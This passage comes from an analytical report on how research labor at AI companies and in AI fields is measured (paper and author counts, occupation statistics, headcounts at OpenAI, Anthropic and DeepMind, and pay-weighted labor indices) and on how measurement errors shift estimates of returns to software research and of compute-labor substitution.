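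Under this formula, the measured r would have to be above 3 for software progress to be self-reinforcing. Even the top of Erdil and colleagues' interval for computer vision, 2.42, falls short of that. The formula is also fairly favorable to labor, because it doesn't cap what extra researchers can achieve with a fixed stock of chips. An elasticity of substitution below 1 would impose such a cap.

### Prolific authors and longer author lists

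Ho and Whitfill count papers because some researchers are more productive than others and publish more. Someone who writes six papers alone adds six to a paper count but only one to an author count. Counting papers is therefore a crude quality adjustment, which could matter because research output is very unequal. But it changes the estimate of r only if the number of papers per author changes over time.

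The two measures are related by

papers = authors × papers per author ÷ authors per paper

where "papers per author" includes every paper with that person's name on it. Suppose a field starts with 1,000 papers, three authors on each, and each person appearing on 1.5 papers. It has 2,000 authors. Some years later it has 4,000 papers with five authors each, and each person appears on two of them, so there are 10,000 authors. Papers rose fourfold and authors fivefold. If software efficiency rose 16-fold in the same period, r is 2 with papers and 1.7 with authors.

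In *Authors per AI Research Paper*, Poleg tracks the number of named authors on AI articles in OpenAlex from 1990 to 2025 and finds that teams are larger than they were three decades ago. He cautions that the number of names doesn't measure how much each person contributed.

If longer author lists reflect more work per paper, a paper count understates the growth of labor and makes r too high. The error is probably modest in a field that grows quickly. For example, if papers double every 23 months and the average paper goes from three authors to five over ten years, adjusting for the extra authors would lower an r of 1.5 to about 1.3.

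But author lists can also grow because teams have started to name people who did very little. In that case the author count rises too fast, which makes the estimate of r too low, while the paper count is unaffected. We can't tell from the names alone which of these happened, so the difference between the two counts is a reasonable measure of the uncertainty.

Paper counts are also a poor guide to the quality of research. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that reviewers in machine learning give too much weight to small gains on standard tests, which pushes researchers toward safe projects. They cite a review of 2,212 studies that used machine learning to detect COVID-19 or predict its course. The review examined the 62 most promising models closely and found none that doctors could use. A paper count would treat each of those studies the same as the paper that introduced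 residual connections.

A less obvious problem is that papers are an output of research. If ideas become harder to find and each paper takes twice as much work, the same researchers publish half as many. Anyone who measures input by counting papers would conclude that research effort had halved and miss the fall in productivity that the calculation is supposed to detect. Erdil and colleagues point out a similar problem with patents, which economists have used to measure both input and output.

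Failed projects often produce no paper. Karl and colleagues describe researchers repeating each other's experiments because few journals or conferences publish negative results. A constant rate of failure would not affect the growth of the paper count. If failures became more common as the field got crowded, the count would understate the growth of effort and the estimate of r would be too high.

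### Where the field begins and ends

The choice of subject codes matters far more than the choice between authors and papers. Karl and colleagues cite two measures of growth in AI research as a whole. In one, the number of papers published each month doubled about every 23 months and passed 4,000 in 2023. In the other, AI publications slightly more than doubled between 2010 and 2021, to almost 500,000. The next table compares both with the number of computer vision authors, using the same rate of software progress (a doubling every 9 months) for all three.

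| Measure of research input | Doubles every | r from the growth ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Authors on computer vision and deep learning | 13 months | 1.45 |
| AI papers published each month | 23 months | 2.6 |
| All AI publications, 2010–2021 | just under 11 years | just under 15 |

Nobody proposes 15 as a serious estimate, since most of those publications had nothing to do with recognizing images. But the narrow count overstates how fast the labor behind image recognition grew, which pushes r down. Many computer vision researchers switched to deep learning after 2012, and they enter the count only when they publish their first paper with both codes. Someone who had worked on image recognition since 2000 might appear as a new researcher in 2014.

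Leaving out older neighboring fields also lowers the estimate of r, because those fields usually grow more slowly. Ho and Whitfill considered adding computer vision papers to the count for language models but saw no good way to separate the useful ones from the rest. The true r is therefore probably higher than a narrow count implies, but as the table shows, this narrows the range only a little.

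A broad count, by contrast, includes many people who do little to advance the best systems. Forethought estimates the number of AI researchers in the world from conference attendance. Fourteen large conferences had 63,000 attendees in 2023, and the biggest had 16,000, so between 16,000 and 63,000 different people went to at least one. Most researchers attend none of them in a given year, which suggests a total in the hundreds of thousands. Forethought adds that the vast majority do not work on improving the most advanced systems. If the share who do changed over time, the number of authors would give the wrong growth rate for research on those systems.

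### Research outside the published record

When an AI company stops publishing, its researchers keep working but no longer appear in either count. Research has also been growing fastest at AI companies. Ho and Whitfill report that these companies nearly double their staff each year, while the number of papers on AI doubles only about every two years. Academia's share of notable AI models has also fallen.

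Suppose the share of relevant research that is published falls from 90% to 50% over five years, while the number of papers doubles every 23 months. Papers would rise about sixfold, but research effort would rise 11-fold. An r calculated from papers would then be about a third too high, so a measured value of 1.3 would mean a true value of about 1. This error is in the opposite direction to the one from neighboring fields, and it may be larger for language models because so much of the work happens inside companies. Partly for this reason, Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate from OpenAI's staff and computing.

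AI-written papers have the opposite effect on a paper count. If AI tools let each researcher write up the same work in twice as many papers, the count doubles with no increase in research. If this happened over five years in which papers again rose sixfold, research would have risen only threefold, and a measured r of 1 should be about 1.6. An author count would mostly avoid this error, unless the tools also brought in people who would not otherwise have published.

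Author counts also leave out any research done by AI systems. That work speeds up progress without adding authors, so r for human labor comes out too high. This hardly matters for Erdil and colleagues' four fields, because the data on software progress end in 2022 or earlier, before AI tools that could write a paper were in wide use. It would matter a great deal if someone extended the same series to 2026.

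## Counting people in AI occupations and on research teams: two academic estimates

Two academic studies estimate how much of AI progress comes from people and how much from computing. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, take their labor figures from employment statistics, which count researchers whether or not they publish, and put them in one equation with computing power. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, also combine people with computing, but measure both for individual papers.

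### Who is in the occupation count

Douglas and Verstyuk measure labor as the number of Americans who work as "computer systems analysts and computer scientists". Their figures start in 1970 and come from IPUMS, a database of census and survey records. They assume that the average ability of these workers stayed constant, citing the occupation's stable premium over the average American wage since 1970. But a stable premium for the whole occupation is weak evidence about the few members who do AI research.

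Most people in this category are not researchers. The Census Bureau's *Occupations in Information Technology* (Beckhusen 2016) found only 15,580 computer research scientists in the United States in 2014, and about 35 times as many systems analysts. Systems analysts typically work out what an organization needs from its computers and improve its systems.

A narrower definition would exclude the analysts but still include some people who apply AI. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025), for example, includes engineers and research scientists at companies that build AI models and those who deploy the finished product. Data on such narrow groups are scarce. *The U.S. AI Workforce* (2021) notes that little is known about American AI workers without PhDs.

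A broad category still gives the right growth rate if AI researchers are a constant share of it, but changes in job classifications make its total less reliable. According to Beckhusen, the Census Bureau split the 1990 category of systems analysts and scientists into eight occupations by 2000.

IPUMS USA's *OCC1990* explains how the database converts newer job titles back to the 1990 categories. For example, IPUMS puts all "gaming managers" with managers of restaurants and hotels, although 35% of them would have been in other categories in 1990. If IPUMS converts computer jobs in the same way, the count can jump even if nobody changes jobs.

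### How the equation produces a 5:1 ratio

Douglas and Verstyuk use a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard equation for the output of capital and labor:

Y = P × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is AI output, K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of workers and P is research productivity. (Douglas and Verstyuk write A instead of P, but A already stands for the level of technology here.) To estimate K, they divided each year's American investment in computers by the price of computing, added up the results and subtracted depreciation.

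The exponent α is the percentage by which output rises when computing rises by 1%. Douglas and Verstyuk inferred it from labor's share of value added rather than fitting it to AI data. In competitive markets, an industry with this production function pays its workers a share 1−α of the value it adds. That share was about 80% in American research and development services in 2017, so α is about 0.20. The same calculation for the whole American economy gives 0.45.

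Computing power doubles about every two years, or half a doubling a year. With an α of 0.20, it adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 doublings a year to output, or one doubling every ten years. The yearly numbers of AI papers and patents have grown at about that rate, so computing power grows five times as fast as output.

This explanation is exact only if growth in labor and productivity adds nothing. In doublings a year, the full equation is

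g_Y = g_P + 0.2 g_K + 0.8 g_L

Computing already accounts for all the growth in papers and patents, so g_P must equal −0.8 g_L. This means research productivity falls whenever the number of workers rises.

The number rose, though Douglas and Verstyuk report that growth slowed a lot after 2000. Beckhusen reports that the number of information technology (IT) workers, a broader group, grew from 450,000 in 1970 to 3.4 million in 2000 and 4.6 million in 2014. That is a doubling about every 13 years over the whole period. If the narrower occupation grew at that pace, research productivity halved about every 16 years.

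The equation fits the record well, explaining 88% of the variation in papers and 93% in patents. Douglas and Verstyuk fitted only the overall level to these data, so the fit does test the predicted growth rate. The test is imprecise, because a prediction that grew 30% too fast every year would still explain 91% of the variation in a perfectly smooth trend. The good fit is therefore compatible with productivity slowly declining, halving about every 33 years.

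Papers and patents were mostly above the prediction in the early decades and below it in the last one, which also suggests a decline in productivity. Douglas and Verstyuk mention another possible reason for these errors. Computing's share of output may once have been lower, so a constant α would make the early prediction rise too steeply. The labor and computing figures are also American, while the papers and patents come from worldwide databases. If the number of researchers grew faster abroad, the count understates the growth of labor and the decline in productivity.

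### Benchmarks and AI's share of the workforce

Scores on standard tests of AI systems improved much faster than the number of papers grew. Douglas and Verstyuk combined results from 8,858 pairs of tasks and datasets into an index, which doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. They think the computing devoted to AI grew faster than computing in general, citing the revenue of the chip designer Nvidia, which rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

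They also cite an estimate that the computing used to train leading AI models doubled every six months over those years. If K grows at that rate, output doubles 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 times a year, or once every 2.5 years, which is close to the growth of the index.

But AI's share of the workforce probably rose too, and Douglas and Verstyuk consider this correction only for computing. Suppose the number of AI researchers doubled every two years, about as fast as monthly AI papers. Labor would then add another 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 doublings a year. With this growth in both labor and computing, the index would have doubled every 15 months if productivity had stayed constant. It took 2.5 years, so productivity must have fallen quickly.

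In both the long-run case and the recent one, computing alone accounts for the growth of output. The same table therefore applies to both.

| Assumed growth of labor | Research productivity halves every |
|---|---|
| None | No fall |
| Doubles every 32 years, like IT workers in 2000–2014 | 40 years |
| Doubles every 13 years, like IT workers in 1970–2014 | 16 years |
| Doubles every 2 years, like monthly AI papers | 2.5 years |

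The benchmark results don't measure research productivity in the usual sense. For papers, Y is the number of new results in a year, but for benchmarks it is the level of performance already reached, so a constant workforce with constant computing would make no progress unless P increased. Douglas and Verstyuk acknowledge that the equation would also imply that productivity had risen if people and computing both declined while the best scores stayed the same.

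### Measuring human capital paper by paper

Besiroglu and colleagues wanted to know whether deep learning makes research depend more on equipment. They studied two computer vision tasks, recognizing what an image shows and locating objects within it. In the notation of Jones's equation, theirs is

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) S^γ C^κ

S is the human capital of the team behind a paper, meaning the team's size adjusted for ability. C is the computing used to train the paper's model.

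To estimate S, Besiroglu and colleagues trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers. The inputs for each paper were the number of authors, the publication and citation records of up to 20 of them, and the rankings and grant funding of their institutions. The network compressed these inputs into a single number, S, and used it with the publication date to predict the paper's citations and the prestige of its journal or conference.

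The network's prediction errors on papers held back from training were at least 40% smaller than those of a linear method given the same information. The network also worked for papers whose authors had published at most twice before, where counts of earlier citations are nearly useless. It adjusts for quality much more finely than counting papers or authors does.

However, citations also reflect fame, so if a well-known laboratory gets more of them for the same work, its staff will seem more able than they are. The inputs also leave out hours, so four people who spent a month on a paper count the same as four equally distinguished people who spent a year.

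Human capital also has no natural unit, as Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge, so we don't know whether a team with twice the score has twice the ability. If the square of the score were the better measure, γ would be half as large.

Besiroglu and colleagues measure the level of technology by the ratio of a model's right answers to its wrong ones. Improving accuracy from 75% to 80%, for example, raises that ratio from 3 to 4, a gain of a third. To measure progress, they compare each model with the standard models that researchers were trying to beat at the time.

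Papers from the same year start from roughly the same stock of knowledge, so Besiroglu and colleagues can estimate γ and κ by comparing those papers, without measuring the stock. But this method doesn't give β, so their results can't provide an r.

The ranges below cover estimates with and without a time trend. Computing's share is κ/(κ+γ), and a company in a competitive market should spend that same share of its budget on computing.

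| Task | Models | Computing exponent (κ) | Human capital exponent (γ) | Computing's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 96 | 0.111–0.140 | 0.246–0.350 | 29–31% |
| Object detection | 40 | 0.246–0.253 | 0.319–0.352 | 41–44% |
| Both together | 136 | 0.145–0.176 | 0.278–0.298 | 34–37% |

People's share is therefore 56% to 71%. Most of the uncertainty comes from measuring human capital. In the combined estimate with a trend, the standard error is 0.076 for human capital and 0.017 for computing. The 95% interval for γ, the human capital coefficient, is about 0.15 to 0.45. With κ, the computing coefficient, held at 0.176, that interval puts computing's share between 28% and 54%. The results changed little when Besiroglu and colleagues randomly left out a few models or compared papers over 6 or 18 months instead of a year.

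The computing figures cover only the final training run, not the trial runs before it, so they leave out much of what counts as research compute. If some teams ran many more trials than others, this adds noise and probably makes the estimate of κ too low. The data also include only papers that reported enough detail to estimate their computing. Those papers may come from teams that used computing unusually well, which would make the estimate too high.

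### Computing's share in the two studies

Douglas and Verstyuk say their 20% share for computing could be an upper limit, because the spending left after pay also covers inputs such as energy. But all the central estimates from Besiroglu and colleagues are higher, probably because the 20% describes research of all kinds. Besiroglu and colleagues found that equipment takes 3% to 20% of research spending in most American science and engineering fields, and that deep learning depends unusually heavily on equipment. Their higher share is more believable for AI, even though it is based on only two tasks and on data that end in 2021.

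Labor's share also determines how high the measured r must be for software progress to sustain itself with a fixed stock of computing. The threshold is 3 with Ho and Whitfill's weight of one-third for labor, 1.6 with the 63% from the combined estimate, and 1.25 with 80%. These thresholds assume an elasticity of substitution of 1, and Besiroglu and colleagues found values very close to 1 in their papers.

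### What happens if the labor figures are wrong

Errors in measuring labor affect productivity estimates more in Douglas and Verstyuk's occupation-based equation, which has a labor exponent of 0.8, than in the paper-based equation, which has an exponent of 0.298. If the true labor were twice the measured amount, research productivity would be 43% lower than the occupation-based equation implies, and a research team's productivity would be 19% lower than the paper-based equation implies. If the true labor were half the measured amount, productivity would be 74% higher in the occupation-based equation and 23% higher in the paper-based one.

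The paper-level data most obviously omit unpublished work. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *The U.S. AI Industry's Demand for AI-Skilled Researchers Is Increasing* compares job advertisements with publications and finds that demand for researchers rose while the number of papers did not. It suggests that less of the companies' work may be suitable for publication, each paper may take more effort, or companies may choose to publish less.

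The reason matters. If each paper takes more effort, S leaves out the extra work, as a paper count does. If companies simply publish less, the exponents can still be right as long as the unpublished projects resemble the published ones, which they probably don't if they use the most computing.

The lower sensitivity of the paper-based estimate also applies only to one team at a time. If a field doubles its researchers by forming twice as many teams of the same size, the human capital behind each paper doesn't change, so comparing individual papers can't measure the "stepping on toes" effect.

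## Staff counts at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek

Staff counts include researchers who publish nothing, so they are the most direct measure of the people who develop the most advanced models. But few AI companies report headcounts regularly, and almost every figure also includes salespeople, lawyers and other staff who do no research.

### Where the numbers come from

The most reliable figures come from filings required by law. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its 2016 tax return lists 52 employees, the earliest figure Epoch AI gives for the company. British companies report their average number of staff in yearly accounts, and OpenAI's British subsidiary averaged 110 in 2025 (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Anthropic disclosed its headcount in 2026, when it registered to sell shares to the public.

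These documents count people in different ways. OpenAI's tax return covers everyone it employed at any time in the year, including those who left. At a fast-growing company, the average headcount for the year is well below the year-end count. If staff grow at a constant percentage rate to 2.7 times their starting number, the average is almost 40% below the year-end figure. An analyst can get a good growth rate from either the average or the year-end count, but not by switching between them.

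For the years without filings, analysts rely on journalists and company statements. Epoch AI's *AI companies* collects these reports, aims to count full-time permanent staff, and rates each figure "Confident" or "Likely". Epoch AI warns that a headcount in a current news report may be months old. At a company that nearly triples its staff each year, a six-month-old count leaves out about 40% of current staff.

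Market research firms such as PitchBook and RocketReach sell staff estimates for thousands of companies. Their methods are not always public but can include collecting LinkedIn profiles and surveying companies. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* uses mostly such estimates and puts OpenAI at about 7,400 people in 2025. It also projects Epoch AI's lower figures forward, and that projection implies OpenAI had 2,500 to 3,000 people that year. The reason for the gap is unknown, though OpenAI researcher Noam Brown has cautioned against the higher numbers.

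Google DeepMind's headcount is hard to compare with OpenAI's because DeepMind is a division of a larger company. Many of OpenAI's employees work in support roles, while people who do the same jobs for DeepMind may be on Google's general payroll. DeepMind also gained staff when it merged with Google Brain, another Google AI laboratory, but the merger added nobody to Google's total research staff.

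### How fast the companies grew

The 2023 figures in the table come from the technology news outlet The Information. The figures in Anthropic's share registration come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The only count for the Chinese company DeepSeek comes from a trade publication, DataCentreNews UK, and is much less certain.

| Company | Date | Staff | Type of source |
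|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2016 | 52 | Tax return |
| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 | Press |
| OpenAI | November 2023 | 770 | Press |
| OpenAI | 2025 | About 7,400 | Market research |
| Anthropic | Start of 2023 | 85 | Press |
| Anthropic | Late 2023 | 300 | Press |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 | About 940 | Share registration |
| Anthropic | 2025 | About 2,300 | Market research |
| Anthropic | 30 September 2026 | About 5,300 | Share registration |
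| Google DeepMind | 2025 | About 6,700 | Market research and press |
| DeepSeek | Undated | 160 | Trade press |

Anthropic's staff grew 62-fold between the start of 2023 and September 2026, or about threefold a year. Growth slowed slightly to an average of 2.7-fold a year (a log growth rate of 0.99) in the last 21 months of that period.

If Anthropic grew steadily between the two figures in its filing, it would have had about 1,900 people in September 2025. The market research estimate of 2,300 was therefore probably somewhat high, but by much less than the disputed figure for OpenAI.

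Combining staff counts from different sources can be misleading. For OpenAI, going from the press figure of 770 in November 2023 to the market research figure of 7,400 in 2025 implies growth of about 3.4-fold a year. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* finds that OpenAI's headcount doubled each year in the market research data alone and grew 1.7-fold a year in Epoch AI's data. Anthropic's headcount grew 2.4-fold a year in the market research data and threefold in Epoch AI's. DeepMind's grew more slowly, at 1.4-fold a year.

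The dates are also uncertain because some estimates specify only a year. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* places those estimates in the middle of the year and reports that other choices could change a growth rate by as much as 0.4, for example from 2.0-fold to 2.4-fold.

The newest figure for OpenAI still needs checking. It comes from an unsigned web page, ontargetish's *Anthropic hits $965B valuation in 5 years, $9.4M revenue per employee*, which mentions a plan to roughly double OpenAI's staff to 8,000 by the end of 2026. If that is right, OpenAI had around 4,000 people when it made the plan, and the estimate of 7,400 for 2025 was much too high.

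### Research staff and everyone else

None of these figures separates researchers from other employees, so the nearest substitute is the mix of jobs that companies advertise. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, examined open positions in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of them at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Over the previous year, the share in sales and related work had risen from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

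Open positions show whom a company wants to hire, which can differ a lot from whom it already employs. One advertisement for a research engineer may lead to ten hires or none. Still, these figures suggest that researchers are probably not a constant share of the staff.

If the share of staff who are researchers falls, research labor could grow much more slowly than headcount. Suppose half of Anthropic's 940 employees at the end of 2024 were researchers, but only 12% of the roughly 4,360 people it added by September 2026 were. The number of researchers would then have grown 2.1-fold, from 470 to about 990, while total staff grew 5.6-fold. The log growth rate would be 0.43 a year for researchers, compared with 0.99 for total staff. If a third of the added staff were researchers, the rate for researchers would be about 0.81.

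Job titles are also an uncertain guide to who does research. A count limited to people with "research" in their titles would miss many people who improve the models. For example, Anthropic advertises jobs building the simulated environments in which it trains its models, and these probably belong in a count of research labor for software. OpenAI also has engineers designing chips, but their work mostly improves hardware.

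### Whitfill and Wu's data on four companies

Headcounts can also help show whether researchers can replace computing. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two at AI companies. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. Their main results use 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the years they list add up to 25. Growiec and colleagues had earlier found an elasticity of 0.7 to 0.8 between researchers and equipment in the whole American economy.

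They assembled four series:

- **Staff.** PitchBook supplied a headcount about once a year. It does not distinguish researchers from other staff, so Whitfill and Wu assume that the ratio between them stayed constant.
- **Wages.** DeepMind's accounts for 2014–2023 and OpenAI's nonprofit filings for 2016–2018 give total staff costs, which they divided by headcount. For the remaining cases they estimated the pay of a mid-level research scientist from job advertisements, news reports and websites such as Glassdoor.
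- **The price of computing.** They used the cost of renting the chips that each company was probably using, adjusted for the number of calculations those chips can perform.
- **Research compute.** They added up the computing used to train each company's notable models in a year and took a third of the total. The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company and year.

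Whitfill and Wu call the last series the coarsest. The wage data also vary in quality, since the figures from the accounts are reliable but the others involve a good deal of estimation.

An error in a headcount can distort both the average wage and the research compute per employee. If PitchBook's figure for DeepMind is twice the true number, both will be half their true values. Such errors make the two appear to rise and fall together, which pulls the estimated elasticity toward 1.

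### Two opposite results

The estimate assumes that companies buy the cheapest mix of staff and computing that gives them the research they want. The elasticity then shows in how much more computing per employee they use when staff become relatively more expensive. In symbols,

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

K is research compute, H is headcount, w is the wage, p is the price of compute, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity. If the price of compute halves relative to wages, companies double their compute per employee when σ is 1 and leave it unchanged when σ is 0.

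With this equation, Whitfill and Wu found a σ of 2.58, so halving the price of computing leads companies to use about six times as much of it per employee. If so, staff and computing are good substitutes, and a company with many more researchers could make progress without a matching increase in computing.

This version treats a calculation in 2014 as just as useful for research as one in 2024. Models have grown enormously, though, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. They measured it as research compute divided by training compute, T, which changes the equation to

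ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + (1−σ) ln T + constant

The estimate of σ then fell to −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would contribute nothing unless the company could also run more large experiments.

The results differ because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. For example, if the price of computing halves but the largest models need eight times as much of it, an experiment at that scale costs four times as much. During the same years, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing, which was getting cheaper if measured in calculations but more expensive if measured in large experiments.

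Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods. The table gives σ, with standard errors in brackets.

| Version | Raw computing | Large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different computing prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
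| Local wages used to isolate changes in pay | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is true of the second column, but the 0.89 in the first column is an exception because it is below 1, the dividing line in their model. The estimate from 2020 onward is also too imprecise to rule out a σ of 1. The evidence that staff and computing are good substitutes is therefore weaker than the figure of 2.58 suggests.

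The estimate near zero also has a serious problem. Whitfill and Wu set research compute to a third of training compute throughout, so the number of large experiments is the same for every company in every year. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. But if the first version were correct, adding training compute to it should not have changed σ, and σ changed drastically. The data don't settle which version is right.

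If AI systems take over the research while the stock of chips stays fixed, σ determines which threshold applies. The threshold for r is 1 if σ is above 1, and 3 if σ is exactly 1 (with a weight of one-third on labor). If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if β is negative. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, since even a fixed team of humans would then make ever faster progress.

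### What uniform quality and a constant research share do to the estimates

Whitfill and Wu also treat all staff as equally able. If more able people cost more, part of any rise in wages pays for better work, so the true price of research labor rises less than the wage. Ignoring this pulls the estimate of σ toward 1.

The size of the error depends on how much of the change in relative wages (the wage divided by the price of computing) comes from changes in staff quality. If better staff account for a fifth of the rise, measured in logarithms, a σ of 2.58 should be about 3.0. If staff became less able at the same pace, it should be about 2.3. The same decline would move the other estimate from −0.10 to about 0.08, which is at least a possible value. A fifth is probably too high in either case, because most of the change in relative wages came from cheaper computing. Uneven quality therefore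 can't explain why the two versions disagree.

A falling research share has a similarly small effect on the first estimate. If the share halved while relative wages rose 32-fold, the true σ would be about 2.8. These errors are small because computing per employee changed so much. They matter more for r, which depends directly on how fast labor grew.

### Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI

Ho and Whitfill's second estimate of r replaces papers with OpenAI's own staff and computing between 2022 and 2025. With both inputs, the growth ratio becomes

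r = g_A / (ε g_K + (1−ε) g_L)

The denominator is the growth rate of research input, and ε is the weight on computing. Ho and Whitfill use log growth rates of 1.1 a year for software efficiency, 1.3 for computing and 0.85 for staff. In other words, efficiency tripled each year, computing grew 3.7-fold and staff grew 2.3-fold. With a weight of 0.67 on computing,

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

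This is just below 1, whereas their estimates from papers were above 1. If computing can't grow, the relevant r is a third of this lower value, or about 0.32.

The simple ratio is more trustworthy here than in most fields because research input is growing fast. At a growth rate of 1.15 a year, half of any gap between current and steady progress closes in about seven months if λ is 1, and in about two years if λ is 0.3. But the calculation assumes steady software progress, as the estimates from papers do.

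The weight comes from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, making compute's share 59%. That share rises to about 75% if the calculation counts only research staff and includes their equity and a wider range of research costs. Ho and Whitfill chose the midpoint of the two shares. At 59%, r is 0.99 before allowing for fixed compute and 0.40 after. At 75%, it is 0.93 before and 0.23 after.

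Newer data fit this range reasonably well. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and $3.152 billion on personnel, so computing and infrastructure made up 74% of the two combined. However, both amounts include the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI quotes an older OpenAI budget that projected $416 million for computing and data in 2022 and $89 million for staff, which puts the share for computing and data at 82%.

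The growth of computing is at least as uncertain. Ho and Whitfill measured it by spending, which misses any increase in how much computing a dollar buys. If each dollar bought 30% more computing every year, g_K would be about 1.56 and r about 0.83.

Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that by November 2026 spending on computing was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Using the OpenAI figure in the formula, with everything else unchanged, gives an r of 1.08. For Anthropic, recent staff growth of 0.99 gives an r of 0.88. Both calculations assume that software efficiency still triples each year and that research gets a constant share of computing. They also leave out the work AI systems now do, which makes them less reliable for 2026 than for earlier years.

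### When the quality of staff matters

Ho and Whitfill count every OpenAI employee as one unit of labor in their growth figure of 0.85 a year, measured in logarithms. If average quality had fallen by 0.3 a year, making the average employee 26% less productive each year, quality-adjusted labor would have grown by 0.55 a year. If quality had risen by 0.3 a year, a 35% annual gain, quality-adjusted labor would have grown by 1.15 a year.

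Over three years, the average employee would have become either less than half as productive or about two and a half times as productive.

| Change in average quality | Growth of labor | r with both inputs | r if computing cannot grow | r if labor is the only input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 0.3 a year | 0.55 | 1.05 | 0.34 | 2.0 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 1.29 |
| Rises by 0.3 a year | 1.15 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.96 |

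The columns differ because of the weight on labor. When the formula includes both inputs, labor has a weight of 0.33, so a change of 0.3 in the growth of quality changes research input by only 0.1 out of 1.15, or about 9%. When labor is the only input, the same change has its full effect of 0.3 out of 0.85, or about 35%.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labor can replace human labor but leaves bottlenecks in experimental computing to later research. In models that omit these bottlenecks, an error in estimating researcher quality has its full effect on r.

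Errors in headcount affect r in the same way. If OpenAI's staff grew 1.7-fold a year, as Epoch AI's data suggest, instead of 2.3-fold, r with both inputs is 1.05, the same as when quality falls by 0.3 a year. The effect is larger in the invented example of Anthropic's research share, where counting only researchers would lower labor growth from 0.99 to 0.43 and raise the company's r from 0.88 to 1.03. For these companies, it may therefore be more useful to find out how many employees do research than how able the average one is.

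Whether any of these adjustments would change a forecast depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is well above 1, plausible errors in quality or headcount can move r across the threshold of 1.

If σ is 1, no plausible correction to labor raises r to 3. Even if quality had fallen fast enough to cancel all of OpenAI's hiring, r would be only 1.26, because computing kept growing. If σ is below 1, correcting r would not change the forecast, because the outcome depends on the sign of β.

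## Pay as a measure of research talent: Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus

A staff count weights a senior researcher and an office manager equally. Economists who measure a country's labor face the same problem with surgeons and cleaners, and they usually solve it by weighting workers by their pay. Anthropic disclosed its spending on staff when it registered to sell shares in the autumn of 2026, so we can try the same method on a leading AI company.

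### How statistical offices weight workers by pay

The economist Dale Jorgenson and his colleagues developed the standard method, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a version of it. They sort workers into groups, for example by education and age, and calculate

Δln L = Σ sᵢ × Δln Hᵢ

L is labor input, Hᵢ is the hours that group i works, and Δln means growth measured in logarithms. The weight sᵢ is the group's share of the total wage bill, averaged over the start and end of the period. Growth in labor input is therefore a weighted average of the growth in each group's hours. Subtracting the growth of total hours leaves the growth of average labor quality.

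The weights depend on the argument that a profit-maximizing company keeps hiring from a group until one more hour of its work adds only as much value as it costs. If a surgeon's hour costs five times as much as a cleaner's, it should also add five times as much value.

Here is an invented AI company in two successive years, with constant pay and hours.

| Group | Staff, first year | Staff, second year | Pay per person | Average share of pay | Log growth of staff |
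|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior researchers | 100 | 120 | $1,000,000 | 35% | 0.18 |
| Engineers | 300 | 450 | $400,000 | 47% | 0.41 |
| Support staff | 200 | 600 | $150,000 | 18% | 1.10 |

Multiplying the last two columns and summing the products gives a log change of 0.45, or 57% more labor. Headcount rose by 95%, so average quality fell by about 20%, only because the mix of staff changed. An analyst measuring research labor alone would leave out the support staff, in which case headcount rises by 43% and the index by 36%.

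A general pay rise has no effect on this index. If everyone's pay doubles in the second year, the shares stay the same and labor still grows by 57%, although the wage bill more than triples. If a bidding war doubles only the senior researchers' pay, more of the weight falls on the group that grew most slowly, and the index rises by 51% instead of 57%, which is a small error for such a large change in pay.

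The index's weakness is its assumption that quality within each group is constant. If this year's senior researchers are better than last year's and earn more for it, the index counts the difference as a pay rise. Someone who believes that pay follows ability could instead use the growth of the whole wage bill as the growth of labor. That would capture better hiring, but it would also count pay increases from any other cause as extra labor.

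### What $106,920 a month measures

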